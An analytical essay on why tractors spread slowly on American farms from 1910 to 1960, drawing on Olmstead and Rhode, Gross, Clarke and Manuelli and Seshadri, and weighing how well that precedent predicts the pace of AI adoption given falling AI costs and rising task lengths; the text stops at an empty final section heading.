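# The slow spread of the tractor on American farms as a precedent for the speed of AI adoption

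## Tractors and horses on American farms, 1910–1960: what the counts show

Between 1910 and 1960, tractors replaced about 23 million horses and mules on American farms. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) cite this change because it took so long. The Economist's *Your employer is (probably) unprepared for artificial intelligence* (2023) uses the tractor as a guide to AI's economic impact. *The AI revolution is running ahead of the workplace* (Rinehart, 2026) places AI in its "Wheat Belt stage", named after the region where tractors first caught on. Other writers focus on the horse. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, the economist Leontief (1983) expected people to lose their leading role in production much as horses had lost theirs on the farm.

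### Farm power before the tractor

In 1910 American farms held more than 24 million horses and mules, three or four to the average farm. White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States* describes how these animals pulled ploughs, disks, harrows, planters, cultivators, mowers and reapers, and took the family and its goods to town. Farmhands still picked corn and cotton by hand. The need for power varied greatly over the year. Ploughing took about 60% of the power used to grow a wheat crop, and it often forced farmers to keep one or two more horses than they could use in any other season. A machine that could only plough therefore had a small market, because it replaced the extra horses but farmers still needed the rest of the team for other work.

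*Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) estimates that feeding a mature farm horse took about three acres of cropland a year. At the peak in 1915, the country's horses and mules ate the crop of 93 million acres. Animals on farms accounted for 79 million of those acres, and animals elsewhere, mostly in cities and mines, for the rest. Horses and mules on farms also grazed some 80 million acres of pasture. By 1960 the cropland used for their feed had shrunk to 5 million acres. Giving up a horse freed about three acres for crops to sell, which was a good part of the tractor's appeal, but a farmer who bought a tractor and kept all his horses saved little feed.

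### What each design took over

Steam traction engines came first but did not spread far. They weighed more than 30,000 pounds with the boiler empty, sank in all but the driest soils and sometimes exploded. The first gasoline tractors, on sale from 1902, still weighed 20,000 to 30,000 pounds. They could plough, harrow and drive a stationary thresher by a belt. The hobby magazine Farm Collector reports that three firms built almost 10,000 tractors in 1912, many of them in the 20,000-pound class. These heavy machines suited breaking new prairie in western Canada, and their market collapsed with the land boom there in 1914.

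Smaller machines followed, first the Bull in 1913 and then Henry Ford's Fordson, the first mass-produced tractor, in 1917. Ford cut its price from $625 to $395 in 1922. By the early 1920s the Fordson made up three-quarters of American tractor sales, according to *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross 2017). It worked with the ploughs, harrows and grain combines that farmers already had, but it could not drive through a field of young corn without crushing it, because it sat too low and its wheels were a fixed distance apart.

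The ordinary tractor could do less of the work in row crops, such as corn and cotton, which grow in spaced rows and need weeding between them. A 1922 trade article that Gross cites put the share of field operations it could do at 77% in common grains and 38% in row crops. By the article's count, a corn farm needed four to six horses for work the tractor could not do, and five or six horses could run the entire farm, so a tractor would have replaced almost none of them.

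International Harvester's Farmall was the first general-purpose tractor, one that could also cultivate between rows of growing crops. It had high ground clearance and adjustable wheels. Olmstead and Rhode date it to 1924, while Gross counts 214 prototypes in that year and puts the start of commercial production in 1925. The Farmall let tractors take over cultivating, the job that had kept most Corn Belt horses employed.

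Horses still had an advantage in some harvesting and hauling. The power take-off, which International Harvester offered after 1922, is a spinning shaft that carries power from the tractor's engine to the machine behind it. Earlier towed machines drew power from one of their own wheels as it rolled over the ground, so the shaft gave tractors an advantage in harvesting that no team of horses could match. Rubber tyres, which Allis-Chalmers introduced in 1932, let tractors haul loads and travel between scattered fields, and in some uses raised pulling efficiency by as much as half. Within six years, 95% of new American tractors had them. In 1934 International Harvester brought out a small one-plough model for farms that had only one horse or mule to replace.

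*Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an online essay, quotes a 1915 tractor sales booklet as saying, "Some horses will always have to be kept". That was a fair assessment given the tractors then on sale. Olmstead and Rhode judge that by the early 1940s most farms no longer needed any horses.

### Counting farms

Economists use the word diffusion for the spread of a technology among its possible users after it comes on the market. They usually measure the tractor's diffusion by the share of farms that had one. The table gives that share from the farm censuses, for the country and for two regions. The West North Central states run from Minnesota and the Dakotas down to Kansas and Missouri, and the East South Central states are Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi. The last column gives Olmstead and Rhode's estimate of the tractor's share of all pulling power on farms, animals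 included.

| Year | Farms with a tractor, US (%) | West North Central (%) | East South Central (%) | Tractors' share of pulling power, US (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 3.6 | 8.4 | 0.5 | 10.8 |
| 1930 | 13.5 | 26.5 | 2.1 | 40.0 |
| 1940 | 23.1 | 44.7 | 3.6 | 64.8 |
| 1950 | 46.9 | 71.8 | 18.8 | 87.7 |
| 1954 | 60.1 | 83.3 | 31.8 | – |
| 1959 (farms), 1960 (power) | 72.3 | 88.0 | 47.2 | 96.6 |
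| 1969 | 80.8 | 88.0 | 70.7 | – |

People usually quote the national figures. The Economist, for example, wrote that fewer than half of farms had tractors "even by the 1950s", which was true in 1950 but no longer true by 1954. The national average is of limited use here because regions differed so widely. Linear interpolation between censuses suggests that half the farms in the West North Central states had a tractor by about 1942, while the East South Central states did not reach half until about 1960.

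In 1940, four in five farms with tractors still kept draft animals. Farms with both made up 18.6% of all farms, while 4.5% had only tractors and 53.0% had only animals. By 1954 the share with only tractors had risen to 37.6% and the share with only animals had fallen to 17.4%, but a fifth of all farms still used both. Olmstead and Rhode treat the mixed farm as a stage in the switch from animals to tractors, and in most cases they attribute it to the tractor's limits rather than the farmer's inertia.

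About a quarter of farms in 1940 reported neither a tractor nor a draft animal. Many of them probably hired a contractor or a neighbour with a tractor. If so, the census understates how many farms used tractors.

Tractors did not outnumber draft animals on American farms until some time in the 1950s. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Innovation, incentives, and technology* puts the change in the mid-1940s, where the lines for tractors and animals meet on its popular chart. But the chart's tractor axis runs to 5 million and its animal axis to 25 million, so there were still five animals for every tractor at that point.

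### Three dates for the halfway point

Head counts are a poor guide to how far tractors had replaced horses, since one tractor did the work of several horses. The date when tractors were halfway to replacing horses varies by more than 25 years depending on what one counts.

Take farms first. The share with a tractor rose from 46.9% in 1950 to 60.1% in 1954, or 3.3 points a year, and a straight line between the two passes 50% in about 1951. (The share never reached 100%. Half of its 1969 level falls in about 1947, which doesn't change the picture much.)

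The tractor's share of pulling power on American farms rose from 40.0% in 1930 to 64.8% in 1940, or about 2.5 points a year. At that rate it passed 50% in about 1934, though it may have done so a little later, because tractor sales slumped in the Depression and picked up only towards the end of the decade. Either date is roughly fifteen years before half of farms had a tractor. The gap arises because the census counts a smallholding with one mule the same as a large wheat farm, and large farms bought tractors first. In 1940, more than 76% of farms with annual output of $6,000 to $9,999 had a tractor, against 23% of all farms.

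The horsepower figure, however, overstates how far tractors had replaced animals. Total farm pulling power grew more than four and a half times between 1910 and 1960, so much of the power from tractors was extra and displaced no animals. In 1940, tractors supplied 65% of the total, but draft animals still provided about two-thirds as much power as they had in 1920.

Both of these are stock measures, which count everything in use, including horses foaled many years earlier. A flow measure counts only each year's new tractors and young animals. Olmstead and Rhode find that from the mid-1920s animals made up only 15 to 30% of new power capacity, except in 1932 and 1933, at the bottom of the Depression. By this measure the halfway point came before the mid-1920s, even though only about one farm in fourteen had a tractor in 1925.

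That last series rates tractors by belt power, the power they could deliver to a stationary machine, which is higher than their pulling power. Olmstead and Rhode acknowledge that using pulling power would give tractors a lower share at the start and faster growth afterwards. A rough check suggests that animals would still account for a minority of new capacity in the mid-1920s. If tractors could pull with only half their belt power, the animals' share would rise from 15–30% to roughly 26–46%.

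The behaviour of horse breeders supports the same conclusion, and this evidence doesn't depend on how engines are rated. By 1923 breeders were raising too few animals to maintain the number on farms. In six important breeding states, the number of licensed stallions and jacks had typically fallen by the mid-1920s to less than a third of its level ten years earlier. In 1931 the Department of Agriculture noted that breeders were producing only half of the million horse colts and 300,000 mule colts needed each year. The average age of the animals on farms rose from about 9 years in 1923 to more than 12.5 in 1935.

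This is why Olmstead and Rhode, whom people often cite to show that the change was slow, call the shift "far more rapid than what has generally been thought". A horse is durable capital. It makes sense for a farmer who has one to keep working it even if he would never buy another, so the stock figures still reflect a decision he made ten or fifteen years earlier. I think they are right that the flow measure captures the choice facing someone who needed new power.

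It is a weaker guide to when farm work, land use and farm jobs changed, because those depended on all the animals and machines in use, both old and new.

### Wheat first, corn later

The tractor also spread in a sequence that the national figures don't show. Gross distinguishes the scale of diffusion, meaning how many potential users have adopted a technology, from its scope, meaning how many uses the technology is fit for. Most research on diffusion takes scope as given, but Gross argues that the tractor's scope grew.

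His data cover 1,033 counties in twelve Midwestern states. He compares counties that had a lot of their farmland in wheat in 1925 with counties that had a lot in corn. He uses difference-in-differences, which adjusts for each county's starting level of tractor ownership, to test whether ownership then rose faster in one kind of county than in the other. Fixing the crop shares at 1925 keeps later crop changes, which tractors might have caused, out of the comparison.

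Between 1925 and 1930, the share of farms with a tractor grew 0.44 percentage points more for each additional percentage point of farmland in wheat. A county with 30% of its land in wheat thus gained about 13 points more than one with none. For corn the figure was 0.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Between 1930 and 1940 the figures were 0.04 for wheat and 0.41 for corn, and over the full fifteen years they were about equal.

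The timing fits factory output. Gross uses serial numbers to reconstruct the output of four firms that built 80% of American tractors. These firms made about 532,000 fixed-width tractors and 51,000 general-purpose ones in 1925–28, and 75,000 fixed-width and 525,000 general-purpose ones in 1937–40. Olmstead and Rhode put the changeover somewhat later, with general-purpose models at only 38% of sales in 1935, but the two accounts match closely by 1940.

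To account for other changes in Midwestern farming, Gross adds controls for farm size, horses and labour costs, mortgage debt, climate, distance from dealers and New Deal relief. The wheat advantage of the late 1920s shrinks from 0.42 to 0.30 points but remains distinguishable from zero. The corn advantage of the 1930s also persists, though it drops to 0.27 in the states that led in adopting hybrid corn. Mechanical corn harvesters were too rare to explain the corn advantage. In 1940, about 10% of Iowa farms had one, while 55% had a tractor.

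Ordinary catching up after fewer purchases in the 1920s probably does not fully explain why corn counties bought tractors in the 1930s. Michigan and Wisconsin, which grew little corn or wheat, also lagged, but they did not catch up until the 1940s. The 1940 census provides more direct evidence because it recorded the model year of each farm's newest tractor. Tractors from before 1930 were much more common in wheat counties, while those from after 1935 were much more common in corn counties. Gross interprets this as wheat farmers using Fordsons and corn farmers using Farmalls.

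Gross also offers a model of why the narrow machine came first. The share of farmers in sector *a* (wheat or corn) who adopt is

D_a = F((z_g + z_a) × T_a)

Here z_a is the quality of tractor features that help only that sector, z_g is the quality of features that help both, T_a is the quality of the implements available to go with the tractor, and F rises from 0 towards 1. Because the terms multiply, a sector without suitable implements buys no tractors, however good they are. In the model, wheat starts with implements and corn starts with none, and general features are more expensive to develop than specialised ones. A manufacturer therefore does best to improve the wheat tractor first. Once those gains run out, general features become worth the expense because they still sell more tractors to wheat farmers. They also give implement makers a reason to design for corn, and refining the tractor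 for corn becomes profitable only after that.

The model's starting point is simplified, since farmers had horse-drawn corn cultivators all along, but Gross shows that a larger market or cheaper research in one sector can produce the same order. The model also implies that firms will spend too little on general features, because part of the profit goes to implement makers. International Harvester came close to doing so when its executives voted in 1921 to stop funding the project that became the Farmall, but special money from the firm's president kept it going. Gross estimates that if tractors had spread through corn country as fast as through wheat country, ownership in the Midwest would have been about a quarter higher in 1930 but hardly any different by 1940.

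Tractor design explains much less about adoption in the South. Cotton farmers in Texas and Oklahoma took up general-purpose tractors during the 1930s. Farmers in the sharecropping states further east could buy the same machines, but fewer than 5% of farms there had a tractor in 1940.

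## Why farmers waited: what regressions and economic models find

Economic historians have asked of every region, not just the South, why so many farmers did without a tractor that seemed to be worth its price. Their usual tool is the threshold model, a calculation of the farm size above which a tractor costs less than horses. Suppose a tractor costs F_T dollars a year to own and v_T dollars to run for each acre it works, while horses cost F_H and v_H. The two cost the same on a farm of

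A* = (F_T − F_H) / (v_H − v_T)

acres. If the tractor costs more to own and less to run, it pays on every farm larger than A*. The historian works out A* from prices, wages, interest rates and engineering data, and then checks whether the farms above it had tractors. If many did not, the historian looks for a friction, meaning anything that keeps a buyer from adopting a technology that would already pay.

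### Credit in the Corn Belt, contracts in the cotton South

In *New Deal Regulation and the Revolution in American Farm Productivity*, Clarke (1991) estimated that nearly twice as many Corn Belt farmers should have bought tractors in the 1920s as actually did. Her threshold calculations covered Illinois and Iowa county by county, and the gap was still wide in 1929.

Her explanation is financial. A farmer could feed horses from his own fields even in a year when corn sold for very little, but he needed cash to buy fuel for a tractor and often to make loan payments on it. Loans were also unattractive. According to Clarke's *"Innovation" in U.S. Agriculture* (1992), farmers in the 1920s paid about 6% interest, and only one farm loan in twelve ran for more than ten years.

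Then, in the middle of the Depression, the share of Corn Belt farmers with a tractor rose from 25% to 40%. Clarke credits the New Deal, through which the Commodity Credit Corporation put a floor under crop prices and the Farm Credit Administration offered cheaper and longer loans.

But the general-purpose tractor spread through the Corn Belt in the same years. According to Fishback, Kantor and Sorensen (2005), in *The New Deal and the Diffusion of Tractors in the 1930s*, White objected that Clarke had too little evidence on how much tractors improved. If better machines lowered the threshold during the 1930s, many farms would have crossed it without federal help.

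Fishback and colleagues tested the effect of New Deal money with data on 3,018 counties. A simple comparison shows no clear benefit from farm loans, but it could hide one because the loans went disproportionately to struggling places. To address this, they predicted each county's loans from factors including its location, its record of swing voting and its representatives' committee seats in Congress, assuming that these factors had no separate effect on tractor buying. With this method, they estimated that each extra dollar of loans per person living on farms added about 0.47% to the growth in tractors over the decade. A county with loans one standard deviation ($76 per person) higher than another's would have ended up with roughly 40% more tractors.

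That is a very large effect, and the variables used to predict the loans do so only weakly. The usual test statistic is 6.9, and economists usually want at least 10. The result makes it more likely that a lack of credit held some farmers back, but the size of the estimate is not very reliable.

Whatley (1985), in *A History of Mechanization in the Cotton South*, attributes the tractor's slow spread there to the harvest, an explanation he calls the Institutional Hypothesis. Workers picked cotton by hand, so a landlord needed far more labour in autumn than in spring. To secure that labour, he signed up families for the whole year as tenants or sharecroppers. Their contracts also covered spring work, so a tractor that ploughed and cultivated saved him very little. Whatley (1987), in *Southern Agrarian Labor Contracts as Impediments to Cotton Mechanization*, adds that the same contracts delayed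 the invention of a mechanical cotton picker.

Whatley also used a threshold, but he selected it statistically. He looked for the farm size that best predicted tractor ownership in 1930 and chose 260 acres. Areas with more share tenancy had fewer farms above that size.

Fishback and colleagues report that the economist Lee Alston sees the causation running the other way, from tractors to tenancy. In his view, tractors made hired workers easier to supervise, so landlords who bought tractors had less use for tenants. Both effects could have occurred, and a correlation between tenancy and tractors can't separate them.

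### Farm size as cause and effect

Olmstead and Rhode object to the threshold model itself, partly because economists using it disagree about which technology has the higher fixed cost. Some count feed as a fixed cost because horses eat whether or not they work. That gives horses the higher fixed cost and implies that small farms should have bought tractors before large ones, when in fact large farms bought them first.

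The calculated threshold is also sensitive to small changes in the estimates, because most studies find little difference in cost between horses and tractors. If a tractor costs $100 a year more to own and saves a dollar an acre, the threshold is 100 acres, but it rises to 200 if the saving is 50 cents an acre. For most of the period, farmers also chose among combinations of tractors and teams of different sizes, each with its own break-even point.

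Cost per acre may not be the right test. Olmstead and Rhode draw here on A. V. Chayanov's work on Russian peasant farms. A family that can't easily hire help can plant only as much as it can plough in time. A machine that ploughs faster lets the family plant more and make better use of its labour in the rest of the year. The family's income can then rise even if ploughing an acre costs more than it did with horses.

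Their main objection is that the model takes farm size as given, when farmers often bought or rented more land because they had a tractor. In a 1916 Illinois survey, about a third of the owners who called their tractors profitable had expanded their farms, by an average of about 120 acres. In the Dakotas, 44% had, by an average of 139 acres.

A small farmer could also spread the cost of a tractor by ploughing his neighbours' land for a fee. With 80 acres of his own and another 80 of theirs, he could reach a 160-acre threshold. In surveys from 1915 to 1922, at least 40% of tractors did some such work, and owners with small farms were much more likely to offer it. Earlier studies had mostly assumed such work was negligible.

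Clarke's method still has some merit over short periods. As Fishback and colleagues point out, a farmer who can't borrow, or can't find land nearby, is stuck with the farm he has for a year or two. The assumption that farm size is fixed is much harder to defend over fifty years.

To separate the two directions of influence, Olmstead and Rhode estimated a pair of equations on data for 48 states in eight census years from 1920 to 1959. In simplified form they are:

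ln(tractor odds) = 0.80 × ln(cropland per farm) + tractor and fuel costs + other terms

ln(cropland per farm) = 0.24 × ln(tractor odds) + land cost and date of settlement + other terms

The tractor odds are the number of farms with a tractor divided by the number without. Nationally, they rose from about 1:27 in 1920 to 2.6:1 in 1959. The other terms cover the share of cropland in small grains, the region and the year. The price variables are all measured relative to farm wages. Each equation also includes variables that the other omits, because they should affect the other outcome only indirectly. The date of settlement, for example, shaped the size of a state's farms but should have affected the appeal of a tractor only through farm size.

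Cropland per farm and tractor ownership each increased the other, and both effects are statistically significant. A 10% increase in cropland per farm raised the odds of having a tractor by about 8%, which would take a state from 20% of farms with tractors to a little over 21%. Doubling the odds of having a tractor raised cropland per farm by about 18%.

Farm size mattered, but its growth explains little of the spread of tractors between 1920 and 1960. Over that period, the log of cropland per farm grew by 0.425 and the log of the tractor odds by 4.260, so farm size accounts for 0.80 × 0.425 ÷ 4.260, or about 8%, of the increase. The falling cost of tractors and fuel relative to wages accounts for another 22%, but this figure is rough because neither price effect is distinguishable from zero on its own.

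The year terms, which capture nationwide changes from one census to the next, account for most of the remaining 70%. Olmstead and Rhode suggest that these changes were better tractors and the spread of information, and contemporaries also stressed improvements in design. But easier credit under the New Deal would also show up in the year terms, so the regression doesn't measure what caused most of the rise in tractor ownership.

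### Cheaper horses

Olmstead and Rhode's second explanation for the delay is the market for horses. Tractors were making teams of horses cheaper, which gave farmers less reason to switch.

Horses last for years and take about three years to raise, so their number can't adjust quickly. When some farmers switched to tractors, demand for horses fell while the supply stayed almost the same, and the price dropped. By 1925 a mature horse was worth less than half its 1915 value after inflation. Tractors also freed land from growing feed and raised farm output, which pushed down crop prices. That lowered the price of feed, the main expense of keeping a horse. A farmer who had not yet bought a tractor therefore had less reason to buy one, even as tractors got cheaper. Olmstead and Rhode argue that this is why so many studies found horses and tractors nearly equal in cost.

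The effect crossed regions because the market for draft animals was national. In the East South Central states, only 1.3% of farms had a tractor in 1925, yet horse prices there had halved since 1920. Some of the horses on the market came from farmers who had switched to tractors. Caterpillar dealers in California, for example, took horses in trade and shipped them to the South to keep them off the local market. Tractor adoption in the West and North thus helped delay adoption in the South, just as manufacturers were introducing models that could work in cotton.

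Horses could not stay cheap, because nobody makes money raising an animal that sells for less than it costs to raise. Olmstead and Rhode measure whether breeding is profitable with the ratio of the price of a mature horse to the cost of rearing a colt. They call it "Dobbin's q", after Tobin's q, which compares the market price of an asset with the cost of producing another one. Breeding is profitable only when the ratio is above 1, because below that anyone who needs a horse can buy a grown one for less than it costs to raise one.

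They built the ratio from a 1912 government survey of rearing costs, updated with prices for feed, labour, land and credit, and compared it with the breeding rate, measured as the number of colts per head of horses and mules, from 1914 to 1960. A permanent 10% fall in the ratio reduced the breeding rate by roughly 7 to 9% over that year and the next three. That response explains the early collapse in breeding, which left farmers using up a stock of ageing animals.

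Sentiment may have made that stock last longer. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, federally inspected plants slaughtered only 19,000. Olmstead and Rhode take this as a sign that farmers were attached to their animals, and think this attachment must have slowed the switch to tractors.

### A model without frictions

Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, doubt that farmers were slow at all. They ask how many tractors farmers would have used if they had faced no obstacles and had responded only to prices at the time.

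In their model a farmer can rent everything he needs, including tractors, in any quantity. This does away with the threshold, because a small farm can rent a small amount of tractor time, and with the need for credit. The custom ploughing that Olmstead and Rhode documented makes the assumption less far-fetched than it sounds. Leaving aside the ages of the tractors, the farmer chooses inputs each year to maximise

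profit = p × F(k, h, n, a) − C_k k − C_h h − w n − C_a a

Here p is the price of farm output, and F is the amount produced from tractor services k, horse services h, labour n and land a. Each C is the yearly cost of one unit of an input, covering rental and upkeep (fuel for a tractor, feed for a horse). The wage is w.

Much depends on how easily one input can stand in for another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, a number for how readily users switch between two inputs when their relative price changes. Manuelli and Seshadri estimate it at 5.46 between tractor work and horse work, which makes the two close substitutes:

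tractor work ÷ horse work = B × (cost of horse work ÷ cost of tractor work)^5.46

B is a constant, and the cost of the work includes the driver's pay. If tractor work becomes 10% cheaper relative to horse work, the ratio on the left rises by almost 80%.

The other two elasticities are 1.7 between tractors and labour and 1.1 between horses and labour. When wages rose, farmers could save on drivers more easily by using more or bigger tractors than by using more horses. Higher wages therefore raised the cost of horse work more than the cost of tractor work, and because the elasticity between tractors and horses was 5.46, a modest gap in cost led to a large shift towards tractors. Real farm wages hardly moved from 1910 to about 1930, halved by 1934 and doubled between 1940 and 1950, which roughly matches the timing of tractor purchases.

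The real price of an average tractor showed little trend after 1920, so on price alone farmers should have bought as eagerly in the 1920s as in the 1940s. Manuelli and Seshadri therefore also measured quality. They used 1,345 observations of tractor models from 1920 to 1955, mostly from data collected by White, to estimate how price varied with horsepower, weight, gears, rubber tyres and other features. Their index of quality more than doubled over the period, and the quality-adjusted price, meaning the price of a fixed amount of useful service, fell by about a third. Much of the later gain in quality was probably extra power, since by White's account the basic design changed little after about 1938.

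Given actual prices, wages and interest rates, the model closely matches the number of tractors from 1910 to 1960, including the slow start. It fits the number of horses less well, predicting too steep a decline after 1940. Its predictions correlate with the actual figures at 0.73 for farm employment and 0.67 for land prices.

The model's close fit for tractors is weaker evidence than it looks. Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of the parameters to match the ratio of tractors to output in 1910 and 1960. They estimated the elasticities from the same ratio of tractors to horses that the model then reproduces, and they adjusted productivity each year so that the model's farm output matched the data. Employment and land prices are a fairer test, because Manuelli and Seshadri did not fit the model to the path of either over the period. Correlations of around 0.7 are decent support, though two series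 with strong trends can be that closely correlated even if they have little connection.

Manuelli and Seshadri then reran the model, holding one factor at its 1910 level each time. With wages fixed, it predicts about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s. With tractor quality fixed, it predicts far too few in every decade, especially after 1940. They call wages the more important cause, but these runs don't clearly support that, because the model still predicts most of the tractors without any wage growth.

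The results also depend heavily on tractors and horses being close substitutes. When Manuelli and Seshadri set all three elasticities to 1, the model predicts far fewer tractors than farms actually had.

In the model, expected improvements reduce demand for this year's tractor by raising its rent, because the owner has to make up for the value it will lose when a better one arrives. The economics blog Conversable Economist explains the finding as farmers sensibly leaving others to fix the problems in early tractors. That is nearly right, but nobody in the model holds off in the hope of a better machine.

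The word "frictionless" applies only to the farmer's decision. Manuelli and Seshadri take the price and quality of tractors as given, and they acknowledge that frictions may have slowed the machine's improvement. Frictions may also have affected prices. According to Olmstead and Rhode, the eight full-line implement makers raised their share of wheeled-tractor sales from about 26% in 1921 to 96% in 1929. When the Depression came, these firms barely cut their prices, so tractors became more expensive in real terms and sales slowed. In the model, these slower sales are farmers' correct response to a high price.

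The model also takes wages as given. But if tractors pushed workers off farms, they affected the wages that were supposed to drive adoption.

The model also doesn't refute Clarke. It uses one representative farm for the whole country, so it can match the national total even if many Illinois farmers were short of credit in 1929. Its interest rate is the cost of a loan and doesn't show whether a farmer could get one.

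### Did horse prices matter?

Olmstead and Rhode treat falling horse prices as an important reason for the delay, above all in the South. Manuelli and Seshadri tested this idea by holding horse prices at their 1910 level in their model, which hardly changed the number of tractors. They explain that the horse itself was a small part of the cost of horse work.

The two positions are less opposed than they seem. In Olmstead and Rhode's mechanism, both horses and feed become cheaper, and they regard feed as the larger expense. Manuelli and Seshadri's test, as they describe it, changes only the price of the animal. Their model counts feed as an operating cost and takes those costs from the historical record, so the run meant to remove the effect still includes any advantage that cheap feed gave horses. A national model also can't show whether cheap horses from elsewhere slowed tractor adoption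 in Mississippi.

Olmstead and Rhode, however, never estimate how much delay the horse market caused. Their regression leaves out horse prices because they regard those prices as partly a result of the tractor's spread. They show that horse prices fell steeply and that breeders responded, but not how many more farmers would have bought a tractor in 1925 if a horse had still cost what it did in 1915.

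The model can be used to answer that kind of question, but only under its own assumptions. With only the price of the animal held fixed, the answer is very few. A run that also held feed prices at their 1910 level would test the argument better.

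## The tractor as an argument that AI will spread slowly

The Economist made the tractor comparison twice in 2023. Its July article opens with the tractor and exaggerates how slow adoption was in the 1950s, but it argues mostly from newer evidence. In 2020 only 1.6% of American firms used machine learning, and only a quarter of business workflows ran on the cloud, a share that had not changed in five years. The magazine expected AI's largest benefits to come only after firms had reorganised around it.

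In December the magazine gave three causes for the tractor's slow spread: early machines were weak, low wages gave farmers little reason to save labour, and farms had to reorganise. It argued that all three also apply to AI.

Deming (2024), in *What steam power and generative AI have in common*, compares AI with the steam engine, which predates the tractor. Inventors developed steam engines for ploughing in the 1830s, but farms still relied on horses in 1920. Steam threshers and reapers saved little as long as farmers had to keep horses to pull them. Deming expects generative AI to need further inventions too before it changes work very much.

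Rinehart, writing two years later, when the models were much better, puts more weight on firms. He argues that companies must clean up their data and redesign their work before they can profit from AI. He also places AI in a "Wheat Belt stage", meaning that it works well in a few kinds of job but has no general-purpose equivalent of the Farmall tractor yet.

The tractor is the slowest case in The Economist's July article. Electricity spread faster, personal computers reached half of offices in "a couple of decades", and the internet was quicker still. The magazine's argument that firms have become more cautious since the mid-2000s doesn't make the tractor a better guide than the internet. The tractor is a good precedent only if the causes of its delay also apply to AI.

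### What the models can do

Deming judged generative AI too unreliable and expensive to disrupt work. He cited experiments in which access to ChatGPT raised productivity by 20 to 25% in coding, professional writing, customer service and consulting. Output per hour of farm labour rose by about 300% between 1930 and 1960. Deming doubted that ChatGPT could make a competent professional in any job four times as productive.

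The two figures are not very comparable. The farm figure covers a whole industry over thirty years and includes the effects of hybrid corn and larger farms, while the ChatGPT figure covers selected tasks soon after the tool's release.

The ChatGPT figure is also out of date as a guide to what AI can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length was about an hour in March 2025 and now reaches 27 hours for public models, on a newer and harder set of tasks, and that it doubles about every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software. A worker who can hand over three days of programming is using a different kind of tool from the one in Deming's experiments.

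A model with a 27-hour task length still fails at half the tasks that long, so the task length doesn't translate directly into productivity. Suppose a worker spends 5 hours setting up and checking the model's attempt, and does the whole 27-hour job himself if it fails. He spends an average of 5 + 0.5 × 27 = 18.5 hours per job, which makes him 46% more productive. To become four times as productive, he would have to average 6.75 hours, so the model could fail only about 6% of the time. On these assumptions AI has already passed Deming's 20 to 25%, but his point about reliability still matters.

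Models are also weaker at tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. In another test, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Work inside companies is also messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths projected from benchmark scores with data OpenAI and Google have published on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the projected task length is 33 times that in OpenAI's data and 41 times that in Google's.

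Rinehart's comparison fits this pattern fairly well. Current training methods reward a model for answers that a computer can check, so they suit coding and mathematics, much as the Fordson suited wheat. They are less suited to work that depends on judgement, as the Fordson was less suited to corn.

But AI use is spread much more evenly than early tractor ownership was. In May 2026, about 40% of information firms and 14% of retail firms used AI, a ratio of less than three to one, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In 1930, a farm in the West North Central states was more than twelve times as likely to have a tractor as one in the East South Central states.

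Improvements to AI also reach users faster than improvements to tractors did. The Farmall came seven years after the Fordson, and farmers then had to buy the new machine, which is why many wheat farmers were still driving old tractors in 1940. An AI company can give all its customers a better model on the same day. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, writes that developers fix most weaknesses within months by collecting tasks that the current model fails and training the next one on them. He runs Anthropic and so has an interest in this being true, but METR's results for coding support him. The results on judgement don't support him yet, since it is hard to train a model on a task when nobody can easily tell whether it got the answer right.

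### Price and wages

In July 2023 The Economist estimated that a complex ChatGPT query cost $1 to $2, so 20 queries in an hour could cost more than the median American hourly wage. The magazine thought AI might take years to become cheap enough for mass use.

The price has since collapsed. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. The benchmarks are standard tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

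Tractors improved far more slowly than AI has. Manuelli and Seshadri's estimates imply that the tractor quality a farmer got per real dollar rose by about 50% between 1920 and 1955, or roughly 1.2% a year. AI, improving 13-fold a year, makes a 50% gain in about eight weeks.

Roodman and Bye find that the price of a given level of AI performance falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Even at the slower rate, a $2 query would cost about 2 cents after three years. Cost is therefore no longer a good reason to expect slow adoption of what ChatGPT could do in 2023.

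The comparison exaggerates how much cheaper useful work has become, because a benchmark score is not a unit of useful work. Manuelli and Seshadri's index is based on the prices buyers paid, so it reflects, at least roughly, what better tractors were worth to farmers. Benchmark scores have no such basis, since nobody buys exam answers. Exam questions also have known solutions and include everything needed to answer them, whereas an office task may depend on a conversation from last week and have no agreed solution.

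Someone also has to check the AI's work. If a job takes $1 of computing and $20 of an employee's time, a 13-fold fall in the price of computing cuts the total cost from $21 to about $20.08, or 4%. Similarly, a farmer who bought a cheaper tractor still had to pay the driver.

A lower price for the same level of ability also doesn't help with jobs that need a higher one. A Fordson sold at a tenth of the price, for example, would still have crushed the corn. Some of the fall in AI prices may be temporary. Nils H. Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, points out that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so customers may be paying less than the service costs to provide.

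Low wages are a weaker part of the comparison. They mattered for tractors because the machine's price hardly moved. Farm wages doubled in the 1940s, which halved the tractor's cost relative to labor. With a 13-fold yearly fall in price, AI's relative cost halves in just over three months. Where the main cost of using AI is the time employees spend checking its work, higher wages could even make it more expensive. Rinehart expects retirements to push wages up, but the shortages he mentions are of electricians, welders and plumbers, whose manual work a language model can't do.

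### How firms use AI

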